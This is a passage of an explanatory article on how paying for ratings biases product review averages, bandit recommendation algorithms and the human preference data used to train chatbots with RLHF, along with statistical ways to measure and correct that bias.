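which falls below 4.3 only when n exceeds 120. Those 120 customers lose 0.3 stars each, or 36 in total. If the shop keeps the coupon instead, new ratings also average 4.48 and nothing pulls the record down. Every further customer then loses 0.3 stars, which adds up to 3,000 stars after 10,000 customers.

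With a drift of 0.17, the figure for top Amazon reviewers, the worse product shows 4.17 and the order never changes, apart from luck. (If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average of 200 ratings would still exceed 4.3 about 3% of the time.) But a drift of 0.17 is enough to reorder two products that are closer in quality. In general, m paid ratings with a drift of δ keep a product that is worse by Δ in the lead for m(δ − Δ)/Δ organic sales:

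| True gap Δ | Drift δ | Organic ratings to restore the order | Stars lost on those sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 120 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 760 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 140 | 14 |

The 200 coupon buyers also got the worse product. With a gap of 0.3 and a drift of 0.48, they lose another 60 stars, which brings the total to 96, or 0.48 per paid rating. So when the drift exceeds the gap and the coupon eventually ends, each paid rating adds regret equal to its drift.

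### Why underrated products fare worse

An underrated product's average stays wrong because the product attracts no customers, whereas an overrated product does attract them, and each organic rating they leave moves its average closer to the truth.

Payment can cause this error too. Yelp reviews that mentioned Groupon were 0.46 stars lower than other reviews of the same businesses. Suppose a voucher lowers ratings by that much, and the shop gives it to 200 buyers of the *better* product. The better product then shows 3.84 stars and the worse one 4.0. About 107 organic ratings would restore the correct order, slightly fewer than in the coupon example, but customers have no reason to buy the product and rate it. The loss of 0.3 stars per customer continues after the shop withdraws the voucher. The 0.46-star gap probably overstates the effect of a voucher, and with a drop of 0.10 the better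 product would have stayed ahead.

Greedy customers can abandon the better product even without drift, as Banihashem and colleagues proved, and downward drift makes this more likely.

Paid exploration doesn't solve the problem if every payment lowers the rating by the same amount. The principal has to pay whenever the better product trails, but paid ratings average 3.84, so the product keeps trailing. UCB and epsilon-greedy would treat it as a 3.84-star product and try it less and less often. Their guarantees don't cover this case, because Liu and colleagues assume drift is never negative. Unpaid recommendations, like those Che and Hörner proposed, could still bring in the organic ratings the product needs.

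### Drift that appears at any payment

The evidence on payment size also fits a drift that appears at its full size, s, with any payment, however small. This may be realistic even if people ignore tiny sums, because shops have a smallest coupon. If a shop never offers less than $5, the drift never falls below what $5 causes. Liu and colleagues assume there is no such jump, so what follows is inferred from their published proofs and is not a result they state.

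The UCB proof begins with a limit on the payment, which can't exceed the picked arm's bonus, √(2 log t / n). That limit still holds, but it no longer limits the drift, since a payment of almost nothing now shifts the rating as much as a large one. Total drift over n paid tries can reach s × n instead of growing with √n, and the average drift can stay at s. UCB can then pick the worse arm for as long as two of that arm's bonuses plus s add up to at least Δ. If s is smaller than Δ, solving for n gives

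n ≤ 8 log T / (Δ − s)²,

plus a constant, and regret remains logarithmic. If s is Δ or more, the condition always holds and the proof gives no limit.

The problem seems to lie in the rule itself, not just in the proof. Suppose s is larger than Δ. When the worse arm trails, the principal pays customers to choose it, the drifted reports average more than the best arm's true mean, and the worse arm's average rating rises. When the worse arm leads, nobody gets paid and its average falls. The two arms' averages therefore stay close, so UCB picks whichever arm has the larger bonus, which is the one with fewer ratings, and each arm ends up with about half the customers. In the two-product example, a drift of 0.48 would lose about 0.15 stars per customer forever, even though the payments would be close to zero.

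Thompson sampling, which did best in the simulations, should have the same problem. If two bell curves have the same centre, each is equally likely to produce the higher draw, however narrow the curves are.

Epsilon-greedy avoids the trap because its random picks don't depend on the ratings. The number of paid tries of an arm therefore still grows only with log T. Each paid try adds at most s to the total drift, so the rest of the proof holds with s in place of l.

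For the two products, the gap of 0.3 stars is 0.075 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem requires c to be at least 480. With a million customers, epsilon-greedy would then pick the worse product at random about 3,800 times. At 0.48 stars per paid rating, this costs roughly 1,800 stars, and the next million customers add only about 160 stars. By comparison, UCB loses 150,000 stars per million customers if it splits them evenly between the products.

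Drift resembles deliberate corruption of rewards, which computer scientists have studied separately. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) measures total corruption by adding up the largest change an adversary makes to any arm's reward in each round. The paper's guarantees weaken only gradually as this total grows, and the algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) tolerates a significant amount without knowing the total in advance. Standard rules are more fragile. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that makes both UCB and epsilon-greedy drop the best arm, using well-placed corruption whose total grows only with log T. Total drift in their own model grows at the same rate, but UCB still works because this drift can only raise ratings, whereas the attack lowers the ratings of good arms. The bounded-corruption guarantees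 do not cover a permanent fixed coupon, since its total drift grows in proportion to the number of customers who use it.

### Raters who follow earlier ratings

Organic ratings correct an inflated average only if that average doesn't influence the raters. Tang and Ho (2019) model this kind of influence, without payments, in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*. Each user has a good experience with probability θ, the arm's quality, and then gives positive or negative feedback that depends on both that experience and the arm's feedback so far. They cite an experiment in which forum posts became more likely to receive upvotes after the platform had inserted one.

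In one version of the model, only the share of positive feedback so far, ρ, influences users. For example, the chance that the next user gives positive feedback might be

w₁ × θ + w₂ × ρ, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The share settles where it equals the next user's chance of positive feedback, which in this example happens only at ρ = θ. It therefore ends up correct, but more slowly than it would with independent users. If the learner knows how users respond to earlier feedback, it can infer the quality from the share. Tang and Ho give UCB a larger bonus to allow for the slower learning and prove that regret grows no faster than a power of log T. The proof requires that any change in the share changes the next user's chance of positive feedback by a smaller amount.

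The same formula applies to the two-product shop's star ratings, and it gives a longer wait when the displayed average influences new raters. The worse product's average falls from 4.48 to 4.3 after 120 organic ratings if new raters ignore the displayed average (w₂ = 0), about 310 if they weight it equally with their own experience, and about 1,900 if they give it 80% of the weight.

Tang and Ho's other version leads to a much worse result. Here users also pay attention to how *many* others have given feedback. They treat their own experience as worth m pieces of feedback, so after n earlier ones the chance of positive feedback is

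(m × θ + n × ρ) / (m + n).

As n grows, each new user's experience has less effect, and the share settles at a random level that depends heavily on the early feedback. With m = 10 and two arms with qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, the worse arm ends up with the higher share about 29% of the time, even after infinitely many ratings of both.

Tang and Ho show that when the shift does not fade, all the feedback an arm will ever get contains only a finite amount of information about its quality, so no estimate of that quality becomes exact. As a result, no bandit algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to the number of users.

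In this version, the 200 coupon ratings would do lasting damage. With m = 10, the worse product's average would be expected to settle at

(10 × 4.0 + 200 × 4.48) / 210 = 4.46,

so most of the inflation would survive any number of organic ratings. This assumes that customers follow the crowd. In Zhao's experiment, people who learned that an earlier review was paid tended to rate the product *lower*, and such a reaction would speed up the correction.

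Tang and Ho propose hiding the feedback history from some users, on the assumption that those users will then report their own experience. The platform hides it from the first T^α of T users, where α is less than 1, and then shows every later user the arm it chose most often in that period. By their theorem, regret then grows roughly as T^(1 − α/2). With α = 1/2, the platform would hide the history from a thousand users out of a million, and regret would grow roughly as T^(3/4). Hiding the history removes the influence of earlier ratings, but it wouldn't remove a drift caused by paying the rater.

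### Products whose quality changes

When quality keeps changing, payments and drift never stop. Chakraborty and Chen report these growth rates, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Change in quality | Rule | Regret | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | UCB with ageing weights | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Sudden | UCB with a recent window | T^(1/2) | T^(1/4) |
| Gradual | UCB with restarts | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
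| Gradual | Epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling with restarts | T^(2/3) | T^(1/3) |

The T^(1/4) growth rate for compensation seems too low. The window covers roughly the last √T rounds, and UCB has to try any arm that has no ratings in the window. The principal therefore pays for a clearly worse arm at least once per window. Since there are about √T windows, compensation should grow at least about as fast as √T.

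The proof for ageing weights holds only when l is small enough that Δ exceeds 4l × √(ξ log n), where n is roughly the number of rounds that still carry weight and ξ is a constant above 1/2. In the simulation with a single swap, Δ is 0.98 and n is about 1,060, so l would have to be below about 0.13, but Liu and colleagues tried values up to 1.1. The condition also becomes stricter as T grows.

A more careful count seems to repair this proof. When the kth of an arm's ratings in the current window arrived, the window at that time already held at least k − 1 of the arm's earlier ratings. The limit on payments therefore decreases from one rating to the next within each window, just as it does over the whole history when quality is fixed. A similar count works for ageing weights, so the regret rates may well be right even for larger l.

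In simulations, regret rises with the amount of change, as the theory predicts. With six swaps instead of one, regret more than doubled to 330 for UCB with a recent window and rose by three quarters to 482 for ordinary UCB. Payments doubled for UCB with a recent window and fell slightly for ordinary UCB.

For gradual change, the bounds depend on how far the means may move in total. Chakraborty and Chen let the means of two arms rise and fall in waves and increased this total from 3 to 24. Regret rose from 156 to 210 for UCB, from 143 to 229 for epsilon-greedy and from 125 to 212 for Thompson sampling. Epsilon-greedy required the lowest payments throughout, 37 to 100, compared with 89 to 150 for UCB.

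### More products than customers can try

Payments can also fail to shrink when no product collects enough ratings. The algorithm in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* avoids this by grouping similar products into cells and trying only one product from each. How well this works depends heavily on the width of the cells, ψ.

Wide cells may leave out the best product. If the true mean changes by at most L per unit of distance, this costs up to L × ψ per round, or L × ψ × T in total. Narrow cells are more numerous, about 1/ψ^d for products with d features, and learning about all of them costs roughly √(T log T / ψ^d). The two costs are equal when

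ψ = (log T / (L² × T))^(1/(d + 2)),

which leads to the rate of T^((d + 1)/(d + 2)) for both regret and compensation.

The wrong cell width can greatly increase regret. In simulations with 20,000 rounds, one feature and a drift of about half the payment, the recommended width gave 17 cells, a regret of 223 and payments of 45. With only 3 cells, regret rose to 2,774, while payments rose only to 52. With 100,000 cells, more than the number of customers, regret was 6,663 and payments were 3,822.

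When there are more cells than customers, UCB can keep picking products that nobody has tried, and their large bonuses allow large payments. With three features and 125,000 cells, payments totaled 9,790, or 0.49 per round. A drift equal to half the payment would average about 0.24 per rating.

A rule that uses narrow cells only around promising products might do better when good products are rare. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* leaves open whether such a rule could also keep compensation low.

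### Tests on people

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people are paid for ratings and an algorithm then learns from those ratings. Some recent studies test other parts of this feedback loop on people.

*Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly among two or three arms. The great majority were best described by one of two strategies. The first was reinforcement learning, in which results gradually change how attractive each arm seems, and the second was a probabilistic form of "win-stay, lose-shift", the tendency to repeat a choice after a good result and switch after a bad one. If shoppers behave like this, some will leave the top-rated product after a bad experience, and an underrated product may get organic ratings that strictly greedy customers would never give it. But the participants chose repeatedly, whereas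 each customer in the bandit model buys only once and relies on other people's ratings.

*Beyond the Stars* (2026) describes an online experiment in which early ratings had a lasting effect. When consumers differed in taste, overall ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted earnings towards the type of consumer that the early ratings happened to favour. Algorithmic recommendations and ratings filtered by consumer type helped, but delaying the disclosure of ratings didn't. This is a reason for caution about Tang and Ho's proposal to hide early feedback, although differences in taste are a separate problem from following the crowd.

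A shop that tests a coupon for a few weeks may miss its most important effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) draws on a large randomized field experiment and argues that standard tests measure users' direct, short-term responses but not how the recommendation algorithm adapts. In the two-product example, such a test could measure the drift of 0.48 correctly but end before customers switched to the worse product.

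## Paid feedback on language models

The shop in the earlier examples learns directly from its customers' star ratings. A language model usually learns from a second model trained to predict what people prefer. Its developers also tend to ask people which of two answers is better, rather than how many stars an answer deserves. Payment can distort these comparisons too, but in somewhat different ways.

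### From a judgment to a chatbot

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides it into three stages. First, the developer trains a language model on examples of good answers. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

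In the last stage, the reward model replaces the raters and scores answers that no person has seen. If the raters favoured long answers, the reward model will probably give them higher scores too, and the finished chatbot will be wordier.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

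P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. Training infers the gap in scores from the recorded choices, so if 80% of raters prefer A, the inferred gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39.

How much this gap changes the chatbot depends on the weight of the penalty, β. If the third stage works perfectly, it multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving answer A instead of answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 0.5, a gap of 1.39 multiplies those odds by 16.

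### Contractors paid for their time

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several replies. According to one instruction guide, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person.

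A contractor on Project Lily therefore applies OpenAI's standards, which may differ from her own taste. Drift from unpaid ratings is also hard to define, since hardly anyone would read strangers' chats without pay. It would be more useful to compare contractors on different pay schemes, or a contractor's judgment with that of the user who wrote the prompt.

Later news reports differ on the pay. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports more than $50 an hour on some assignments, while People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* gives $50 as the maximum. An hourly wage doesn't depend on which reply the contractor prefers, so it gives her no direct reason to favour one. It doesn't reward careful reading either, unless the employer checks the work or the contract rewards accurate labelling.

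Some contractors let a chatbot do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three people working on various OpenAI projects, and two of them said that contractors had been fired for this. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is one anonymous worker's impression rather than a measured rate, and it leaves out anyone who wasn't caught.

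The companies employ other contractors to look for AI use. These reviewers watch for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. They are not allowed to use detection software, which one internal document calls unreliable. Most of these signs would help them spot a critique written by a chatbot, but not a rating, which contains no writing. If a contractor asks a chatbot which reply is better and waits a few minutes before clicking, a reviewer has little evidence that a chatbot was used.

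A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. None of these accounts shows that hourly pay caused the behaviour, because they don't compare these workers with similar ones who were paid differently. One contractor who admitted using AI blamed joyless work and the need for "a little boost".

### Users paid for each comparison

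Yupp, an American startup, paid ordinary users to compare chatbots. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million in funding and more than 500 models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users typed a prompt, saw answers from at least two models, chose the one they preferred and explained why. They received credits for this feedback, which they could spend on more prompts or exchange for money. Yupp promised more credits for better feedback and used the choices to rank the models on a public leaderboard.

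Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* describes a journalist's test of Yupp. Each round of feedback ended with a digital scratch card, usually worth between 0 and 250 credits, with 1,000 credits worth a dollar. Yupp paid out at most $10 a day and $50 a month. The journalist made $6 in about 30 minutes. Unless bonuses made up part of that sum, it would have taken 24 rounds even if every card had paid 250 credits. That is one round about every 75 seconds, which leaves little time to read two answers and judge them properly.

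She noticed that she earned more when she selected more of the listed reasons, such as clarity or depth. The cards were so random that this could have been luck. If it wasn't, Yupp was rewarding people for ticking boxes, which they can do without reading closely.

Prompts about coding, image generation and logic puzzles also tended to earn more. Someone who wants credits would ask about these topics more often, and the models' ranking would then depend more on how well they handle puzzles than everyday questions. But neither account of Yupp suggests that the payment depended on *which* answer the user preferred.

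Yupp eventually had over 1.3 million users and more than 800 models, and collected millions of preferences a month, according to Nico's newsletter article *Paid to use AI*. Several AI companies paid for the data, but Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026. Its founder, Pankaj Gupta, wrote on X that it had not achieved a strong enough fit with the market, according to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*.

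Nico gives three reasons for Yupp's closure. Interest had moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks with tools, as the founders also said. Users tired of comparing answers and mostly wanted one system that worked. And AI companies were buying much of their feedback from specialists with doctorates. The companies may have doubted the quality of paid crowd judgments or just needed people who could judge harder work, so Yupp's closure is not evidence that payment biased its data.

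### Free usage in return for data

OpenAI has offered developers free daily usage of its models in exchange for sharing the data they send to and receive from them. Developers who accept don't have to rate anything, so there is no rating for the free usage to change.

The offer mainly affects whose data OpenAI receives. Free tokens matter more to a student than to a bank, and a hospital may be unable to share its patients' data. Some developers may also run jobs they would never have paid for. OpenAI could then receive many prompts from hobby projects and few from hospitals, even if everybody who accepts the offer uses the models honestly.

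Selection bias can occur without payment. International Business Times Australia notes that ChatGPT's consumer plans allow training on conversations unless the user opts out. People who care most about privacy are therefore probably underrepresented in the training data.

### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a reward puts a rater in a good mood and makes her like every answer a little more. If it adds the same amount b to both scores, it has no effect on the comparison:

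(r_A + b) − (r_B + b) = r_A − r_B.

The chance that she picks A stays the same, and so does the gap the reward model learns. This holds for any formula in which the choice depends only on the difference between the scores. Likewise, a generous rater and a strict one can make the same comparisons even if they would give very different star ratings.

A thumbs-up or star rating applies to a single answer, so the effect of payment can't be removed by subtracting a second answer's rating. Suppose a developer pays for feedback on a new version of its chatbot but not on the old one, and 70% of users like each version's answers. If payment raises the share of thumbs-up by 10 points, the new version gets 80% and looks better than the old one. The shop had the same problem when it gave coupons for only one of its products.

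Paying the same amount for every thumbs-up would usually preserve the ranking of answers but could shrink the differences between them. Suppose an answer with score r has a 1 / (1 + e^−r) chance of a thumbs-up, and payment adds 1 to every score. An answer that 90% of users liked without payment would then get a thumbs-up from about 96%, and one that 70% liked would get one from about 86%. The difference falls from 20 points to about 10 because the better answer has less room to rise.

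Comparisons lose their advantage when payment raises one answer's score more than the other's. If it raises the scores by b_A and b_B, the inferred gap is wrong by b_A − b_B. A developer that paid people only when they chose its own model would create this bias, much like a seller who pays only for five-star reviews. But payment can also raise scores unequally when it doesn't depend on the choice. If being paid puts raters in a good mood, and that mood adds 0.4 to the scores of cheerful answers and nothing to sober ones, raters will choose the cheerful answer 60% of the time when the two are equally good.

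In the Amazon reviews, payment seemed to add about 0.37 stars more to the worst products than to the best, so it may also help bad chatbot answers more than good ones. If it does, a comparison between a very good answer and a very bad one would understate their difference. The Amazon result may partly come from the five-star limit, though, which a comparison doesn't have.

Raters also have preferences that a developer may not want, whether or not payment strengthens them. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analyzed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Yupp's users judged answers to their own prompts, so a model could win their votes by agreeing with them. Contractors on Project Lily judge answers to other people's prompts and may notice flattery more easily.

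The selection effect doesn't cancel out either. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are programmers and half are casual users, and 80% of the programmers but only 30% of the casual users prefer a detailed answer to a brief one. Overall, 55% of users prefer the detailed answer. If a payment changes nobody's preference but brings in three casual users for every programmer, only 42.5% of the comparisons favour the detailed answer, and the reward model learns to score the brief one higher.

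### Raters who don't read the answers

If a rater earns the same whether or not she reads the answers, she may choose at random. Suppose 30% of raters do this, and 80% of the others prefer A. The random choosers split evenly, so the share recorded for A is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%.

The inferred gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. The 30% is only an illustration, since Cox's reports don't include a rate. The effect is larger for answers that differ more:

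| Careful raters who prefer A | Recorded share for A | True score gap | Inferred score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Random choices don't change which answer gets the higher reward, but they make the trained chatbot less likely to give the better one. With a β of 0.5, the drop in the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.90 means that training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 6 instead of 16.

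The developer could offset this by lowering β, but no single value would correct every row, because the gap shrinks by less than a third in the first row and by almost two thirds in the last. The recorded share for A can't exceed 85% however bad answer B is, so the inferred gap can't exceed 1.73. The reward model would therefore give a terrible answer nearly the same score as a bad one.

Random choices also make feedback more expensive. They shrink the preferred answer's recorded lead to 70% of its real size, so when careful raters are almost evenly split, the developer needs about twice as many comparisons to tell which answer they prefer.

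Deliberately choosing the worse answer does twice as much damage as choosing at random, because it takes a vote from the better answer and gives it to the worse one. If 15% of raters did this, an 80% preference would again become 71%. The contractor who told Cox about doing this doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. That is correct if only one of 300 equally active raters does it, since an 80% preference would become 79.8%.

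Careless raters are more harmful if they all use the same shortcut. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of all raters pick the longer one without reading either. The shorter answer then gets only 49% of the votes and loses. More ratings won't help, because the new raters would include the same share of careless raters.

Contractors who copy a chatbot's judgment could also bias the ratings. Those who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, and a developer that treats agreement as a sign of quality may trust their ratings more than those of careful people who disagree. The reward model would then learn the chatbot's preferences, which the developer would mistake for people's.

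### Whether raters have a preference to report

Even a rater who reads both responses carefully may not prefer either. An unpaid user can then ignore the question, while a contractor usually has to choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers too often treat such choices as real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research. In one classic study, people answered the same political questions months apart, and on several issues their two answers were only weakly related.

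Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. In the first, the rater has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. In the second, she forms a weak preference on the spot that depends on the wording or context. In the third, she has a genuine preference. In the fourth, the measurement fails, for example because one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

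A share of 71% could therefore come from careful raters with a mild preference for A, or from a mixture of careful raters with a strong preference and others who chose at random. Asking the same people again can help tell these cases apart. If everyone has a fixed opinion, they will all repeat their choices. If 30% choose at random each time and the rest repeat their choices, about half of the random raters will contradict themselves, so about 85% of all choices will match. But this test won't show whether two raters understand "helpful" differently, because each may be consistent.

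The measured results come from two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Removing annotators at random would also reverse some verdicts. If five annotators call a prompt harmful and four don't, dropping two of the five changes the verdict, so the 18.6% is not the share of verdicts that were wrong. The shift in mean ratings is more worrying if it runs mostly in one direction, since random removal would leave the mean roughly unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the inconsistency as biased in direction. Even so, an annotator who rates inconsistently may be weighing real considerations differently each time, and dropping her would discard useful information.

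They propose testing annotations for consistency before training on them, then excluding or giving less weight to responses that reflect no preference, and improving the questions where the measurement failed. The two results show that the choice of annotators can matter a great deal, but they don't show that a chatbot trained on the filtered data would serve people better.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged stress at work, for instance from reading disturbing material, may change which answers a rater prefers. They present this as a hypothesis, with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they do not measure whether stress changes preference labels. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from ranking answers.

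Their mathematical argument holds whatever causes the change. Suppose rested raters choose A 80% of the time and tired ones 60%, and half of all ratings come from each group. The recorded share for A approaches 70% as ratings accumulate. With 10,000 ratings, the margin of error is about one point, so the developer would have a precise estimate that is still about 10 points below the correct 80%. If tiredness instead made some raters favour A and others favour B by the same amount, its effects would roughly cancel out.

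Raters who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a hundred raters is only about as precise as that of nine independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checking whether raters agree won't remove a bias they share.

Neither paper establishes that payment has an effect. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted annotators by consistency, not by pay, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention compensation only as one of several conditions that affect annotation quality. Applying the results from shop reviews to AI feedback is therefore an inference, and some of the causes apply better than others.

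Reciprocity toward a seller seems unlikely to matter much for a contractor, who gets the same wage whichever answer she prefers. Yupp's scratch cards may have put users in a good mood, but much of that effect should cancel out when they compare answers. The hope of future rewards probably affects contractors too. It gives an Amazon reviewer who wants more free products a reason to be generous, but a contractor who wants more work has a reason to give the rating that the people checking her work expect, even when she disagrees with it.

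## Measuring and correcting the bias

A platform can measure how its payments affect ratings by offering them to randomly chosen customers and comparing those customers with the rest. To do this, it has to record with each rating what it offered the customer, who funded the offer, when the customer learned of it and what price they paid. It should also record offers that led to no rating, since otherwise it can't tell how many extra raters the payments brought in.

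### How many ratings a test needs

Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ stars, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Each group then needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

ratings. That is about 545 per group for a drift of 0.17, the figure for Amazon's top reviewers, and about 70 for the 0.48 gap between paid and verified reviews. A difference of 0.07, as on Airbnb, takes about 3,200.

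The shop needs more customers than that, because many don't leave a rating. At the response rates in Airbnb's experiment, collecting 545 ratings per group would take about 2,250 customers without a coupon and 1,470 with one.

Few products sell in such numbers, so most shops would have to pool their products and estimate one average effect. Finding out whether payment affects good and bad products differently requires more ratings. To detect a 0.17-star difference between the two effects, a shop needs about 1,090 ratings in each of four groups, four times the total for the simple test.

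### Separating drift from selection

As on Airbnb, random offers make the two groups of buyers alike, but the buyers who leave ratings may still differ between the groups. The difference between the average ratings is therefore the drift plus the change in the selection effect. In the earlier example with 100 headphone buyers, this difference was a drop of 0.14 stars.

Sometimes the shop needs only the total. If it pays for ratings of one product and not of another, adding 0.14 back to the first product's rating makes the two comparable, provided payment affects both in the same way. The shop needs the drift itself if it plans to change the offer, or if it wants to know what all its buyers think.

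One solution is to get nearly everybody to respond. The shop could pick a small random sample of buyers, offer half of them the payment and follow up persistently with both halves. Even if 95% of each half respond, the silent 5% could have given all ones in one half and all fives in the other. That leaves a margin of error of 0.2 stars in either direction, enough to hide a drift of 0.17 but not one of 0.48. Silent buyers are unlikely to be so extreme, so the actual error would probably be smaller.

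With lower response rates, the shop can still calculate limits on the drift if it assumes that the payment discouraged nobody from rating. On Airbnb, this assumption implies that about 65% of the ratings in the coupon group came from guests who would have rated anyway. Nobody knows which ratings those were, but their average was 4.89 if they were the highest 65% and 4.10 if they were the lowest. Without the coupon, such guests averaged 4.48, so their average drift was between −0.38 and +0.41 stars. Even 655,000 listings can't narrow this range, because it comes from missing ratings, not random error. If the coupon had increased the number of ratings by only 3%, the range would have been about 0.11 stars wide.

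A shop that wants to know how a discount affects ratings can avoid most of the problem by paying every buyer the same amount for leaving a rating and randomizing only the discount. The discount has to come as a surprise after the purchase, for example as a partial refund, because a discount announced earlier changes who buys. The shop should check that buyers with and without the discount respond at the same high rate, since a refund may make some customers more likely to leave a rating. If they do, the difference between the two groups' ratings is a good estimate of the drift caused by the lower price. It doesn't measure the drift caused by the payment for rating, which both groups received.

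### Subtracting, down-weighting and discarding

Once the shop has an estimate of the total difference between paid and organic ratings, it can subtract that from the paid ones. It could also give paid ratings less weight, or throw them away. Suppose a product has 20 organic ratings and 80 paid ones, payment raises the average by 0.17 stars, and the shop has estimated this from 545 ratings per group. The errors below are relative to the average the product would have with unlimited organic ratings:

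| Method | Bias | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all ratings equally | +0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Give paid ratings half weight | +0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Use only organic ratings | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Subtract the estimated effect | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Discarding the paid ratings is the worst choice here because the 20 that remain are too few. It becomes a better choice as ratings accumulate, because more ratings reduce random error but not bias. If four fifths of the ratings are always paid, using only the organic ratings is more accurate than averaging all of them once there are more than about 43 organic ratings. After about 340, it is also more accurate than subtracting the estimated effect of payment, because that estimate has its own random error of about 0.06 stars, which more ratings of the product don't reduce.

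Ignoring paid ratings also creates a problem for a bandit algorithm that pays customers to try an arm because it has few ratings. If those tries don't count, UCB's bonus for the arm never shrinks, so UCB keeps picking and paying for it without learning anything.

Subtraction did best in the table because the shop knew the right amount to subtract, on average, for this product. But on Amazon, paid reviews were inflated by about 0.45 stars for products near the bottom of their category and 0.16 for those near the top. Suppose a product from each group has an organic average of 3.6 and 4.4 respectively, so their paid averages are 4.05 and 4.56. Subtracting the mean inflation of about 0.30 from both gives 3.75 and 4.26, which leaves the gap at 0.51 stars instead of the organic 0.80. Subtracting the same number from two fully paid products also doesn't change which one is rated higher.

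Correcting the ratings can also create new mistakes. If a third product has only organic ratings and averages 4.3, the best product, corrected to 4.26, ranks below it. Because the best product is now underrated, this error may last.

The shop could instead make the correction depend on quality. In this example, it would multiply the differences between paid averages by about 1.57, which restores the gap of 0.80. This also multiplies the random error by 1.57, so the shop needs about two and a half times as many ratings for the same precision, in addition to the ratings it used to estimate the factor.

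Down-weighting is cruder but safer when the shop knows little about how payment affects ratings. It reduces the damage whether payment raises or lowers ratings, and whether or not the effect varies between products. But the best weight depends on the size of the effect. In the example above, it is about 0.3 for an effect of 0.17 and 0.05 for an effect of 0.48.

Weights can also correct for who responds, if the platform knows which groups are underrepresented. In the earlier chatbot example, a payment brought in three casual users for every programmer, although the two groups were equally common. Counting each programmer's comparison three times restores the correct 55% preference for detailed answers, but it makes 100 comparisons only as informative as 75 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't help if the programmers who respond have different tastes from those who don't.

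### Making flattery pointless

Platforms can also design payments that give people less reason to distort their ratings. The simplest change is to have the payment come from someone who gains nothing from a good rating, so that customers gain nothing by inflating theirs. Amazon's Vine programme works roughly this way, and its ratings weren't inflated. But a neutral payer doesn't make the raters representative, and Airbnb's coupon still changed the average rating.

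The platform can also set the payment before the customer has tried the product and pay it regardless of what she writes. Setting it early keeps a seller from making the offer only to customers who already seem pleased. A customer who trusts that she will be paid regardless need not fear losing the payment if she complains. In the eBay experiment, Cabral and Li offered a rebate for any feedback, and complaints about slow shipping still seemed to become rarer. Li and colleagues point out that eBay did not enforce the rebate, so buyers may have feared that they would lose it if they complained. A guarantee from the platform would remove that fear, but not the gratitude or good mood that a reward can bring.

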